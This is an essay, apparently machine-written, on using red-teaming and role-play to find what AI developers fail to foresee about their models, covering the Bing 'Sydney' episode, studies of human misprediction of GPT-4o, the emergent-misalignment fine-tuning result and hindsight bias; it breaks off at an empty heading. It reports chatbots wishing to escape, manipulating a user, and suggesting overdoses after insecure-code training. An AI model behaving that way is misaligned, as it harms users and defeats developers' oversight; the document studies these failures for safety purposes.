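# Red-teaming to find what AI developers fail to anticipate about their own models

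## What a blind spot is and what red-teaming is meant to do about it

Red-teaming is the practice of assigning people to challenge an organisation's assumptions by taking the view of an adversary or an outsider. Companies that develop artificial intelligence mostly use the word for attempts to make a model produce harmful output before its public release. A smaller and less settled practice tests the developer's own expectations. Staff or outside analysts try to predict how a model would reason and act in situations nobody planned for, either by spending a long time with the model or by playing its part. The chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023 is an early and well-documented example of a developer failing to anticipate its model's behaviour.

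### The Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat function that ran on GPT-4, a large language model from its partner OpenAI. It listed the problems its teams were working on: misinformation, content blocking, data safety, and the promotion of harmful or discriminatory material (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft tested the new Bing for months before launching it. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, staff began exploring GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, with no additional safeguards on the model. They tried to produce harmful responses, find avenues for misuse and learn what the model could and could not do. Specialists then attacked the Bing application over many rounds, while other testers without hostile intent looked for shortcomings. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies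 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that more than 20 experts from fields such as law, policy, engineering and security probed the raw model, and more than 50 took part in weekly sprints on the application. Conversation itself did not take everyone by surprise, since a research manager at Microsoft later recalled realising that the team's framework for measuring harm would have to extend to "dynamic conversations".

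Then the public began using Bing's chatbot. The best-known exchange involved Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, recounted that the chatbot's replies gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, declared love for Roose and called his marriage unhappy. Some odd exchanges began with ordinary requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who collected early examples on his weblog, reproduced one in which a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, Bing gave it as 12 February 2023.

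About a week after launch, Microsoft reported in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model at times reflected the tone in which a user addressed it. The post's often-quoted admission that there was something "we didn't fully envision" is not about these replies. It refers to people using the search assistant for general discovery of the world and for "social entertainment", a few of them in sessions that lasted two hours.

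In another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced its remedy, a cap of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but even that small share is many conversations for a search engine.

Two Microsoft executives concluded that laboratories cannot find such things. Jordi Ribas, the head of search, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that the company had learned more from real users in two weeks than "in several months in the lab". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that Roose's discoveries would be "impossible" to make in the lab, as Mollman reported. Ribas's remark is plausible, but Scott's is too strong, because a single tester can hold a conversation of 15 questions if they think to try it and keep going after the useful part is over. Microsoft's published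 material does not show whether any tester did this, or what the testers expected to happen if someone did.

### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a developer is confident but wrong about how its model will behave, or has no expectation at all. A team that is unsure but estimates a one-in-five chance of hostile replies in long chats does not have a blind spot there, even if the estimate is wrong, because it knows it might be mistaken and can test the model. The definition refers to kinds of situation because no developer can have an expectation about every sentence a model might produce.

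Sometimes nobody imagined the situation. By Microsoft's own account, the use of Bing as a companion comes close to being such a case. People cannot assign a probability to an event that has not occurred to them, so the developer will not notice that anything is missing from its plans.

In other cases someone imagined the situation but judged the behaviour unlikely. A tester might suggest that the chatbot could become hostile to its user, and colleagues might answer that hardly anyone would see this because it would take such contrived prompting. There is no public record of such a discussion at Microsoft, but the company reasoned similarly afterwards. In its first-week post, it assured users that the scenario took "a lot of prompting" and that most of them would not run into it.

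In other cases someone knew and the organisation did not act, as when OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 although some of its testers had felt that something was off. Bing may be another example, but the evidence is thin. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* also quotes a second user, who described similar replies from December. Mollman could not confirm that the first user's quoted replies were authentic. A Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had been testing in India since late 2020. The Decoder's headline claims more than this evidence supports. The posts show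 that a warning reached a company forum, but there is no public evidence that anyone on the Bing team read it.

Each kind of failure needs a different fix. If nobody thought of a situation, the developer needs a way to generate new ones. If people thought of it but misjudged the odds, they need practice and feedback in judging odds. If someone gave a warning that never reached a person who could delay the release, the organisation needs a way to pass such warnings on, and imagining more situations will not help. An outsider cannot say with confidence which of these fixes Microsoft needed for Bing, because the company published no record of what its staff had expected. A developer that writes down its forecasts beforehand, as in the prediction evaluations some researchers have proposed, can at least tell afterwards where it went wrong.

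### Why behaviour cannot be read off the design

With most software, an engineer can read the code to find out what a program will do in an unusual case, but a language model's behaviour isn't written out in code. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. Further training on examples and people's ratings shifts its output towards what the developer wants. Nobody writes a rule for how the model should respond to, say, a bored user late at night, so its response is a by-product of everything that went into the training.

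Developers can steer a model directly to some extent. Microsoft gave Bing a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions that accompanied every request. One such instruction might tell the system to reply in the user's chosen language. But these instructions are more text for the model to process, and their effect depends on the same training, so even an engineer who knows every word of them has to run the system to see how it responds.

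Conversation makes a model's behavior harder to predict. At each turn, Bing sent the model the user's latest message, the metaprompt, the top search results and the recent chat history. That history included the model's own earlier replies, so one strange sentence could influence the next reply, and a small deviation could grow. A tester who tried each question in a fresh session would never see this happen. The number of possible conversations also rises very quickly with length. If a user can continue in ten meaningfully different ways at every turn, five turns allow 100,000 different conversations and fifteen allow a thousand trillion. Microsoft's cap on session length prevented most of these conversations, which was a reasonable emergency measure but left the model's behavior in them unexplored.

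Testers can also miss rare behaviours because they have far fewer conversations with a model than the public will. If a behaviour turns up in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that testers see it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a thousand test conversations give a chance of a little under 10%, while a million conversations with the public would produce about a hundred cases. The formula overstates the testers' chances, because it assumes that they talk to the model as the public will. Microsoft acknowledged that users would have "millions of different kinds of conversations", and it widened its coverage with automated simulations in which an artificial user followed expert-written templates for conversations that could turn harmful. This method produces many more conversations of the kinds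 experts have thought of, but it is much less likely to produce kinds they have not.

### Two meanings of red-teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). After the attacks of September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency set up a unit called the Red Cell, and the US Army began to teach officers techniques for challenging the assumptions in their own side's plans.

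In this older sense, a red team reasons as the adversary would and, given what the adversary knows and wants, predicts what it will probably do. Events can prove such a prediction wrong, and it is useful because it corrects what the blue side believes.

The usual sense of red-teaming in AI comes more directly from computer security, where red teams attack a system to find its weak points. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. In practice this often means searching for inputs that make the model say something it should not. The result is a collection of examples, each of which a developer can use to repair the model or build a larger test.

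A search of this sort can succeed and still leave the developer's picture of its model as wrong as before. If a team finds 500 prompts that draw abusive language from a chatbot, the developer learns that abuse is possible and can train against it. But the developer doesn't learn how often abuse would occur without such prompts, or how the chatbot behaves when a friendly user keeps talking to it for hours. The search also starts from a list of harms, such as misinformation and discriminatory content, and a chatbot's declaration of love to a newspaper columnist doesn't fit well under either. Incentives narrow the search further. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including Bing's, and found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there.

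But Feffer and colleagues also report that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft deliberately made its first round open-ended, and its second, which worked from an established list of risks, still found new ones. Bing is therefore not a clear example of a narrow search failing where a broad one would have succeeded. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has lost the critical thinking of the original practice by concentrating on flaws in finished models. That seems to describe the field's emphasis accurately, but we can only guess whether restoring that critical thinking would have caught Sydney's behaviour.

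Cold War analysts had to imagine Soviet decisions because they could not test them directly. This older method is still useful to AI developers, even though they can run their models as often as they like. Running the model is better than guessing for any situation already on the test list, but people have to decide what goes on the list and which of many thousands of candidates deserve close attention. They make both choices based on what they expect, so a wrong expectation directs testing at the wrong situations.

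### Immersion, role-play and self-projection

Immersion means spending a long time talking with a model, reading transcripts of its conversations and studying how its developer trained it, all in an open-ended way. The hope is that a person develops a feel for the model, as an experienced nurse does for which patients are about to get worse, and begins to expect behavior that no specification mentions. The users who kept Bing talking for two hours were doing this without a plan. The worry is that familiarity raises confidence faster than accuracy, so someone who has read a thousand ordinary transcripts may become more certain that the next one will be ordinary.

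In role-play, a person acts as the model, using its instructions, the information it would have and the goals it is assumed to pursue to decide what to do as the situation develops. For Bing, one employee could have worked from the metaprompt while a colleague played a journalist who kept asking about hidden rules and secret wishes. An hour of this would at least have exposed people who had been thinking about search to a long, personal, aimless conversation, although the player's answers might not have resembled the model's.

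Developers might fail to anticipate a model's behavior because of self-projection, which means predicting that another mind will choose as one would oneself. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. An American officer playing Moscow in an exercise, for example, may make decisions that are sensible only for an American. Similarly, a person playing a search assistant remembers being at work, finds it absurd to profess love to a stranger, and so predicts that the assistant won't do it. Bing's model had no such embarrassment to hold it back, and according to Microsoft, its replies tended to take on the user's tone. Because language models learn from human writing, "what would I say?" is often a fair first guess in everyday situations. Self-projection fails where the model differs from the person guessing, which is where a developer most needs the warning.

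A red-teaming exercise can be vivid and change what every participant believes, yet still make their forecasts worse. Suppose a team gives a 5% probability that a long chat will contain a hostile reply, then raises it to 40% after a day of role-play. The new forecast is better if the model does this in 35% of long chats, but much worse if the true rate is 2%, in which case the team will now spend testing time on a minor problem. Participants will feel they have learned about the same amount in both cases, so only a comparison with the model's actual behaviour can show whether immersion and role-play improve predictions or merely change them. No published controlled trial seems to have made that comparison with developers and their own models. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting research and psychology, mostly from studies of people predicting other people, and it is uncertain how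 well it applies to language models.

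## How well people predict model behaviour without any exercise

Several studies show how well people predict AI models unaided, which is the baseline a red-teaming exercise has to improve on. The participants were members of the public or researchers, and their tasks ranged from guessing how a chatbot would divide some money to guessing which of two research methods would score higher. None of the studies tested a developer's staff on their own model. Developers know far more about their models than the public does, but they are still reasoning about something unlike themselves, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

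### The public's predictions of GPT-4o

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment with 300 members of the American public, recruited in January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first made nine decisions for themselves, such as how much of 100 tokens, which converted into real money, to give to a stranger or stake on a gamble. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choices when it made the same decisions on behalf of a human user. They could read the exact instructions the chatbot had received but weren't told which model it was, and they earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the true figure.

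| Decision | People's own average choice | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Stake part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
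| Give away part of 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens, which the recipient gets doubled | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens, which the recipient gets halved | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The largest miss in percentage terms came in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Participants expected GPT-4o to cooperate about half the time, but it did so 10% of the time. They also underestimated how many of 100 tokens it would give away, by 17 in the simplest version of the giving problem and by 31 when the recipient got double.

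Someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed the chatbot would choose as the average human does would have predicted its choices almost as well as the participants' average prediction did, and better on the first gamble. There, participants expected GPT-4o to stake slightly more than people do, but it staked little more than a third as much. Individual predictions varied widely, so they were often further off than the averages suggest. In the simplest giving problem, their standard deviation was about 26 tokens.

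### Two ways of assuming that the model is like us

He and colleagues separate two mistakes that could produce such errors. Let H be the average human choice in a problem, M the model's choice and X the choice of the person making the prediction. In their theory, the person predicts:

prediction = H + r(M − H) + ρ(X − H)

The number r is the share of the real difference between the model and people that a person anticipates, and ρ (rho) measures how much the person's own taste affects the prediction. Someone with accurate beliefs would have r = 1 and ρ = 0. If r is below 1, the person thinks the model is more like people in general than it is, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. A value of ρ above 0 is self-projection.

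They estimated r as |P − H| / (|P − H| + |P − M|), where P is the participants' average prediction. The estimate is 1 when people predict the model perfectly and 0 when their prediction equals the human average. Across the nine problems it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these values are a little high, because the formula ignores direction. For example, the first gamble scores 0.15 although the participants' prediction moved away from GPT-4o's choice.

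The economists estimated ρ by comparing participants. Everyone was predicting the same number, so if nobody projected, generous and stingy participants would have made the same forecast on average. But in every problem, participants' own choices helped predict their forecasts, with slopes between 0.15 and 0.49. In the simplest giving problem the slope was 0.35, so a participant who gave ten more tokens than another expected GPT-4o to give about three and a half more, on average. In six problems the economists could correct for noise in people's own choices, which raised the slopes to between 0.41 and 0.55.

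Generous participants expected more generosity from the chatbot even when they predicted how it would divide 200 tokens, a decision they had never made for themselves. The economists included this prediction to check whether participants were only repeating answers they remembered from the first half. Participants' choices in the other giving problems explained between 11% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in the gambles explained less than 4%, which suggests that people project a specific trait such as generosity. Some of this may be sensible guesswork about a system trained on human writing, but that doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

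In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices. The slopes were similar, between 0.22 and 0.59, and slightly higher on average than for GPT-4o, so people projected themselves onto strangers at least as much as onto the chatbot. Yet their average predictions were far more accurate. They expected 56% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (the true figure was 55%) and gifts of 24 tokens out of 100 (the true figure was 20). The two groups of participants differed somewhat in age and background, but the difference in accuracy is large.

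The formula explains how both results can be true. Self-projection raises generous people's predictions and lowers stingy people's, so averaging a group's answers largely cancels it. The resulting prediction is close to the human average, which makes it accurate for people but not for GPT-4o. A developer that polls more of its staff can therefore expect to reduce the error from self-projection if the staff differ in the relevant trait, but averaging won't correct an assumption they all share.

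Participants used AI tools on about two days in a typical week, and He and colleagues found no evidence that those with more AI experience predicted more accurately. Neither more experience nor more time spent on a prediction was associated with much less self-projection. This mildly suggests that contact with models isn't enough to make people good at predicting them, although casual use is very different from studying a model's transcripts for weeks.

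These numbers come from one older model that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the economists expect that newer models may behave more as people imagine. They think self-projection will last longer because it arises from differences between the people predicting, whatever the model does. They also work out how an improvement in a model can leave users worse off. A user who sensibly avoided a badly mismatched model may start delegating decisions to a slightly better one that still isn't good enough.

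### What people conclude from one answer

Participants in these experiments never saw the chatbot's choices, but in practice people adjust their expectations of a model after watching it do something. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this adjustment in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which someone who has seen a model answer one question revises their belief about whether it will answer another correctly.

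They too recruited members of the public through Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects from law to arithmetic. After a pilot study showed that most random pairs of questions left people's beliefs unchanged, the researchers used an algorithm to pick pairs that were more likely to change them. They collected 18,972 examples.

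A small language model could learn to predict when people would revise their beliefs. Given one pair of questions that changed the majority's belief and one that didn't, it assigned a higher probability of change to the first 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also suggest that people learn more from failure. On random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

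Some of the revisions were mistaken. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, solve a problem about consumer spending became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. Others saw it correctly identify what Hume thought morality rests on and became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described a clear wrong, but it couldn't. These would be fair inferences about a human student, since someone who can do the harder task can nearly always do the easier one. They fail for a model that can do the harder task but not the easier one.

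Vafa and colleagues also argue that the mismatch between people's beliefs and a model's results is worse for more capable models when mistakes are serious. They scored how well the two matched as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how heavily misplaced confidence counts. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, when α was 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It had the worst score when α was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on it.

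The second half of that result is weak. At the strictest setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and gaps that small could easily be noise. The calculation also used a small language model's estimates of people's beliefs instead of their actual answers. GPT-4 still had the best score for a user who wants to be 90% sure. The individual failures are more persuasive than the ranking, though current models would probably not make those particular mistakes.

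The study concerns correct answers, so it can only suggest how people judge a model's conduct. Still, a tester who sees a model refuse a crude request for dangerous information may well become more confident that it will refuse a subtler one, and that confidence may be unjustified for the same reason. Such blind spots are hard to notice because the tester has evidence and reasons from it as they would about a colleague.

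### The insecure-code result

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes an experiment on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they gave it a small amount of extra training after it was finished. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills when they said they were bored.

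Evans told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the model gave such answers 6% of the time on questions the team fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a smaller set chosen because they brought out the effect. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of attempts. The same question could produce a list of dinner guests made up of Nazis in one attempt, and one with Gandhi and Martin Luther King in the next.

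The team ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on almost the same requests with secure code produced little or no effect. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a computer security class, also mostly removed the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, summarises the original experiments the same way and notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model built for coding. The cause therefore seems to be the concealed harm to an unsuspecting user. Evans tentatively suggests that a model can learn to do this more easily by making the assistant's whole character more malicious than by becoming malicious about code alone, although he says that nobody fully understands the effect.

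The team made the discovery by accident while testing whether models can describe their own tendencies. A model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with its developers' goals, and Betley began asking it unrelated questions to check whether the rating was accurate. Evans told AXRP that he was sceptical at first, because the extra training might have broken the model and left it answering at random.

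Before publication, the team also checked whether others would have predicted the result. Researchers rated a list of possible experimental results that included the real one, without knowing that the team had already found it. Evans described this to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, as "a little survey". He recalled that people did not expect the result, but did not say how many responded or what ratings they gave. He added that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

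Surveying people beforehand was a good idea because the result can seem almost obvious to someone who has heard the explanation about the assistant's character, and they may sincerely believe they would have predicted it. The survey also made prediction easier than it is in practice, since the real result was on a list and respondents only had to judge whether it was plausible. They still judged it unlikely. A developer planning tests would first have to think of asking a coding model about dinner parties, and the survey cannot show how many researchers would have thought of that.

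But the survey is weak evidence of how often researchers are wrong in general. The team asked about this result because it had surprised them, and a result that surprises one group will usually surprise others. Measuring researchers' accuracy would require asking about a whole series of experiments, including those that came out as expected.

Evans also gave 80,000 Hours an example involving a developer's own models. Anthropic trains some internal versions of its Claude models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a model without safeguards would be. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended and that its staff did not know about while using them. This is close to what red-teaming for blind spots is supposed to prevent. However, it is one case, told by an outsider, and it doesn't show what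 Anthropic's staff would have predicted if asked.

### Researchers forecasting experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers about a set of results. Each question described two methods from a published paper, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and asked which had scored higher on most of the paper's tests. Random guessing would be right half the time. Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The specialists answered questions about 45 pairs and spent an average of nine minutes on each answer.

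The majority vote of the five specialists was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Taking only the best performer on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those performers after seeing their scores on the same questions, so the figure overstates their accuracy. The specialists didn't have a strong shared view either. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins.

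The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and connected it to a search tool for papers, and it got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%). Wen and colleagues call this a large margin over the experts. With so few pairs, though, chance typically shifts a score by about seven percentage points, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The model's score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much more reliable, but no human attempted that set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models can also learn this kind of forecasting.

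Before its extra training, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance, at 51.9%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs labelled with their winners, it reached 77%. The gain disappeared when the team also trained it on its own written reasoning for correct answers. The descriptions therefore did contain clues to the outcome, and feedback on thousands of past cases was enough for a capable model to find them. No human specialist gets feedback on that scale, which may partly explain why years of experience helped them so little.

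Choosing the better of two methods is a different skill from predicting how a model will treat a lonely user, and a specialist could have one without the other. Predicting the results of AI safety experiments is somewhat closer to predicting model behaviour. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), three or four researchers predicted the results of each of six such experiments. On average, 39.8% of their answers were fully correct, 27.6% partly correct and 32.6% wrong.

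### Whether more capable models are more predictable

If people predict models poorly today, they might do better as models improve, because more capable models may behave more consistently. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested this consistency in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Their predictor was a statistical formula, so the study shows how predictable the models are in principle, not whether people can predict them.

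They gave nine models, from a small Google model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, determine from the transcript of a party game whether a given player was the hidden "werewolf", and forecast the results of social science experiments. They asked the models about each case in 16 ways, sometimes requesting a probability and sometimes a decision or a bet.

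The formula assumes that all 16 answers depend on a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. For each way of asking, the log-odds that the model answers yes are a + b × (the log-odds of z), where b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even when the formula had not been fitted to that setting or that way of asking. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the researchers rephrased a choice as a bet with the same odds, but the strongest models hardly did.

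This helps developers somewhat. If a model's answers are consistent, a tester can infer more about the others from each one and needs fewer of them. But the formula relied on a sample of the model's own answers, and blind spots often involve behaviour that nobody has tested. A consistent model can also still behave unlike a human. Participants in the economists' experiment would have been just as wrong about GPT-4o if it had made exactly the same choices every time.

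The insecure-code result gives reason for less optimism. Evans told AXRP that GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, gave hostile answers considerably more often after the same training. GPT-4.1 could be called more coherent, since its bad character showed more reliably across topics, and a person who had seen a few of its answers could have predicted many of the others. But a person who had seen none, and expected a coding assistant with a narrow bad habit, would have been wrong about more of GPT-4.1's conversations than GPT-4o's.

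Even a capable model can give different answers to the same case on different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, neither of them among the strongest, reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A tester who reads one careful, well-argued response to an unusual situation may therefore confidently expect the same view from a model that would have reached a different one on another run.

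## Recording and scoring predictions before the exercise

To find a blind spot, a team needs to know both what the model does and what its developer expected, and testing the model reveals only its behavior. Suppose a team spends a day on role-play, then runs some long conversations and finds that its chatbot turns hostile in a third of them. One engineer is astonished, and another says everybody already knew. Both may be sincere, because people remember their earlier expectations badly, so nobody can settle the argument unless the team wrote down its forecasts before the exercise.

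### How people misremember what they expected

Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they believe it was more predictable than it really was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read only the passage. For each of the other groups, the passage ended with a sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened.

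Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who knew no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed Britain had won gave it 57%. Believing Britain had won also led students to give more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

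Asking people to set their knowledge aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average rise was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when students guessed the answers of others who didn't know the outcome. Even a manager who tries to be fair will therefore probably overestimate what a testing team could have foreseen.

People misremember real forecasts in the same way. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

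In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". A written forecast can disprove only the first, which is the one a team needs to check. They add that surprising outcomes can produce especially strong hindsight bias once people find an explanation for them. The insecure-code result may be an example. Roese and Vohs also distinguish the bias from ordinary learning. A team should change its view of a model after a surprising test, and it errs only if it then believes it held the new view all along.

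Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications, records one success with 890 participants and two failures that may be versions of the same study. A 1977 study of how people judge scientific results is closer to the present case. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of it, with 608 participants and a somewhat smaller effect than the original.

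Participants need to write down their forecasts before the exercise starts, not just before the tests. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had 292 people estimate the populations of countries. People showed hindsight bias even when they received only indirect information relevant to their estimates, but not when they received irrelevant information. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a related study in which people who showed this bias also became better at estimating new cases. Role-play and immersion provide plenty of related information, so participants could learn something useful from a day's exercise and forget that they hadn't known it that morning.

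There is some evidence that writing a prediction down doesn't change how obvious the result feels later. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether preregistration, the practice of filing predictions and plans before a study, protects researchers from hindsight bias, and found no relationship. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the team asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed, and the correlation with preregistration was −0.01. The record can still be used as evidence, because a colleague can read the old forecast whatever its author now feels.

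The record has to be specific. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. A lower share might be expected if filing a plan made researchers stricter with themselves. IKG Blog's *New Publication*, from Bielefeld University, lists what a good preregistration contains: the expected pattern of results, the measures, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, the planned analysis and a time stamp. A developer's forecasts need much the same details.

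### Prediction evaluations

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes prediction evaluations, a formal way to test how well someone understands a model. The person or team making the predictions first receives the results of an initial set of tests on the model. An administrator then prepares a separate set that covers a wider range of conditions, such as more varied requests or web access that the model did not have before. The predictors read a description of the new tests and commit to an answer for each one before anyone runs them. A judge then compares the answers with the results.

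The predictors must not be able to run the held-out tests. In Chan's main example, a regulator examines a developer, which has an obvious motive to cheat, so the developer works in a monitored environment. He expects less of a problem when a company tests its own staff, though someone may still try a quick prompt out of curiosity. The related proposal *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* would use new prompts for every attempt, so that developers could not learn the answers from an earlier round.

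Chan also suggests that the administrator can describe the held-out tests only in general terms, describe only some of them, share fewer of the initial results, or restrict the predictors' time, computing power or contact with the model. These limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. An exercise based on immersion depends on contact with the model, so the organiser can let participants talk to it freely but keep the held-out situations out of those conversations.

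A prediction score means little without a baseline. Chan proposes comparing it with the score of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power went into training it. A developer that predicts no better than they do probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. Chan also treats accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but that works only when about half the answers are yes. If a model passes nine tests in ten, someone who always predicts a pass will be right 90% of the time.

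Sometimes a simple calculation can replace the reference group. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives an example from testing Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average result of other models on the same topics correlated at 0.37 with Llama's behavior. Llama's own predictions correlated at only 0.20, even though it had seen the exact questions. This is one illustrative case, but a developer could easily make the same comparison. Staff who predict no better than the average of other models haven't shown any special knowledge of their own model.

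Chan has doubts about whether predicting test results is worthwhile. A developer that is unsure how far its results generalise could simply run a wider range of tests without predicting anything. If these also went well, the developer might be justified in trusting the model even if some results surprised it. Prediction accuracy might also vary too little between people or between models to be worth measuring each time. If nobody can predict test results well, a company needs to learn that only once. Chan also leaves open how feasible such predictions are. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) partly answers this by testing how well language models forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions. The models struggled to predict exact scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder.

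The first doubt is the most serious. If a company has to choose between running more tests and collecting forecasts, it should usually run more tests, because only a test result is direct evidence about the model. But the company will run many of those tests anyway, and asking staff for forecasts beforehand takes perhaps an hour. As Chan points out, testing can't cover everything, so it helps to know how reliable the staff's expectations are about the rest.

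### Turning a worry into a question

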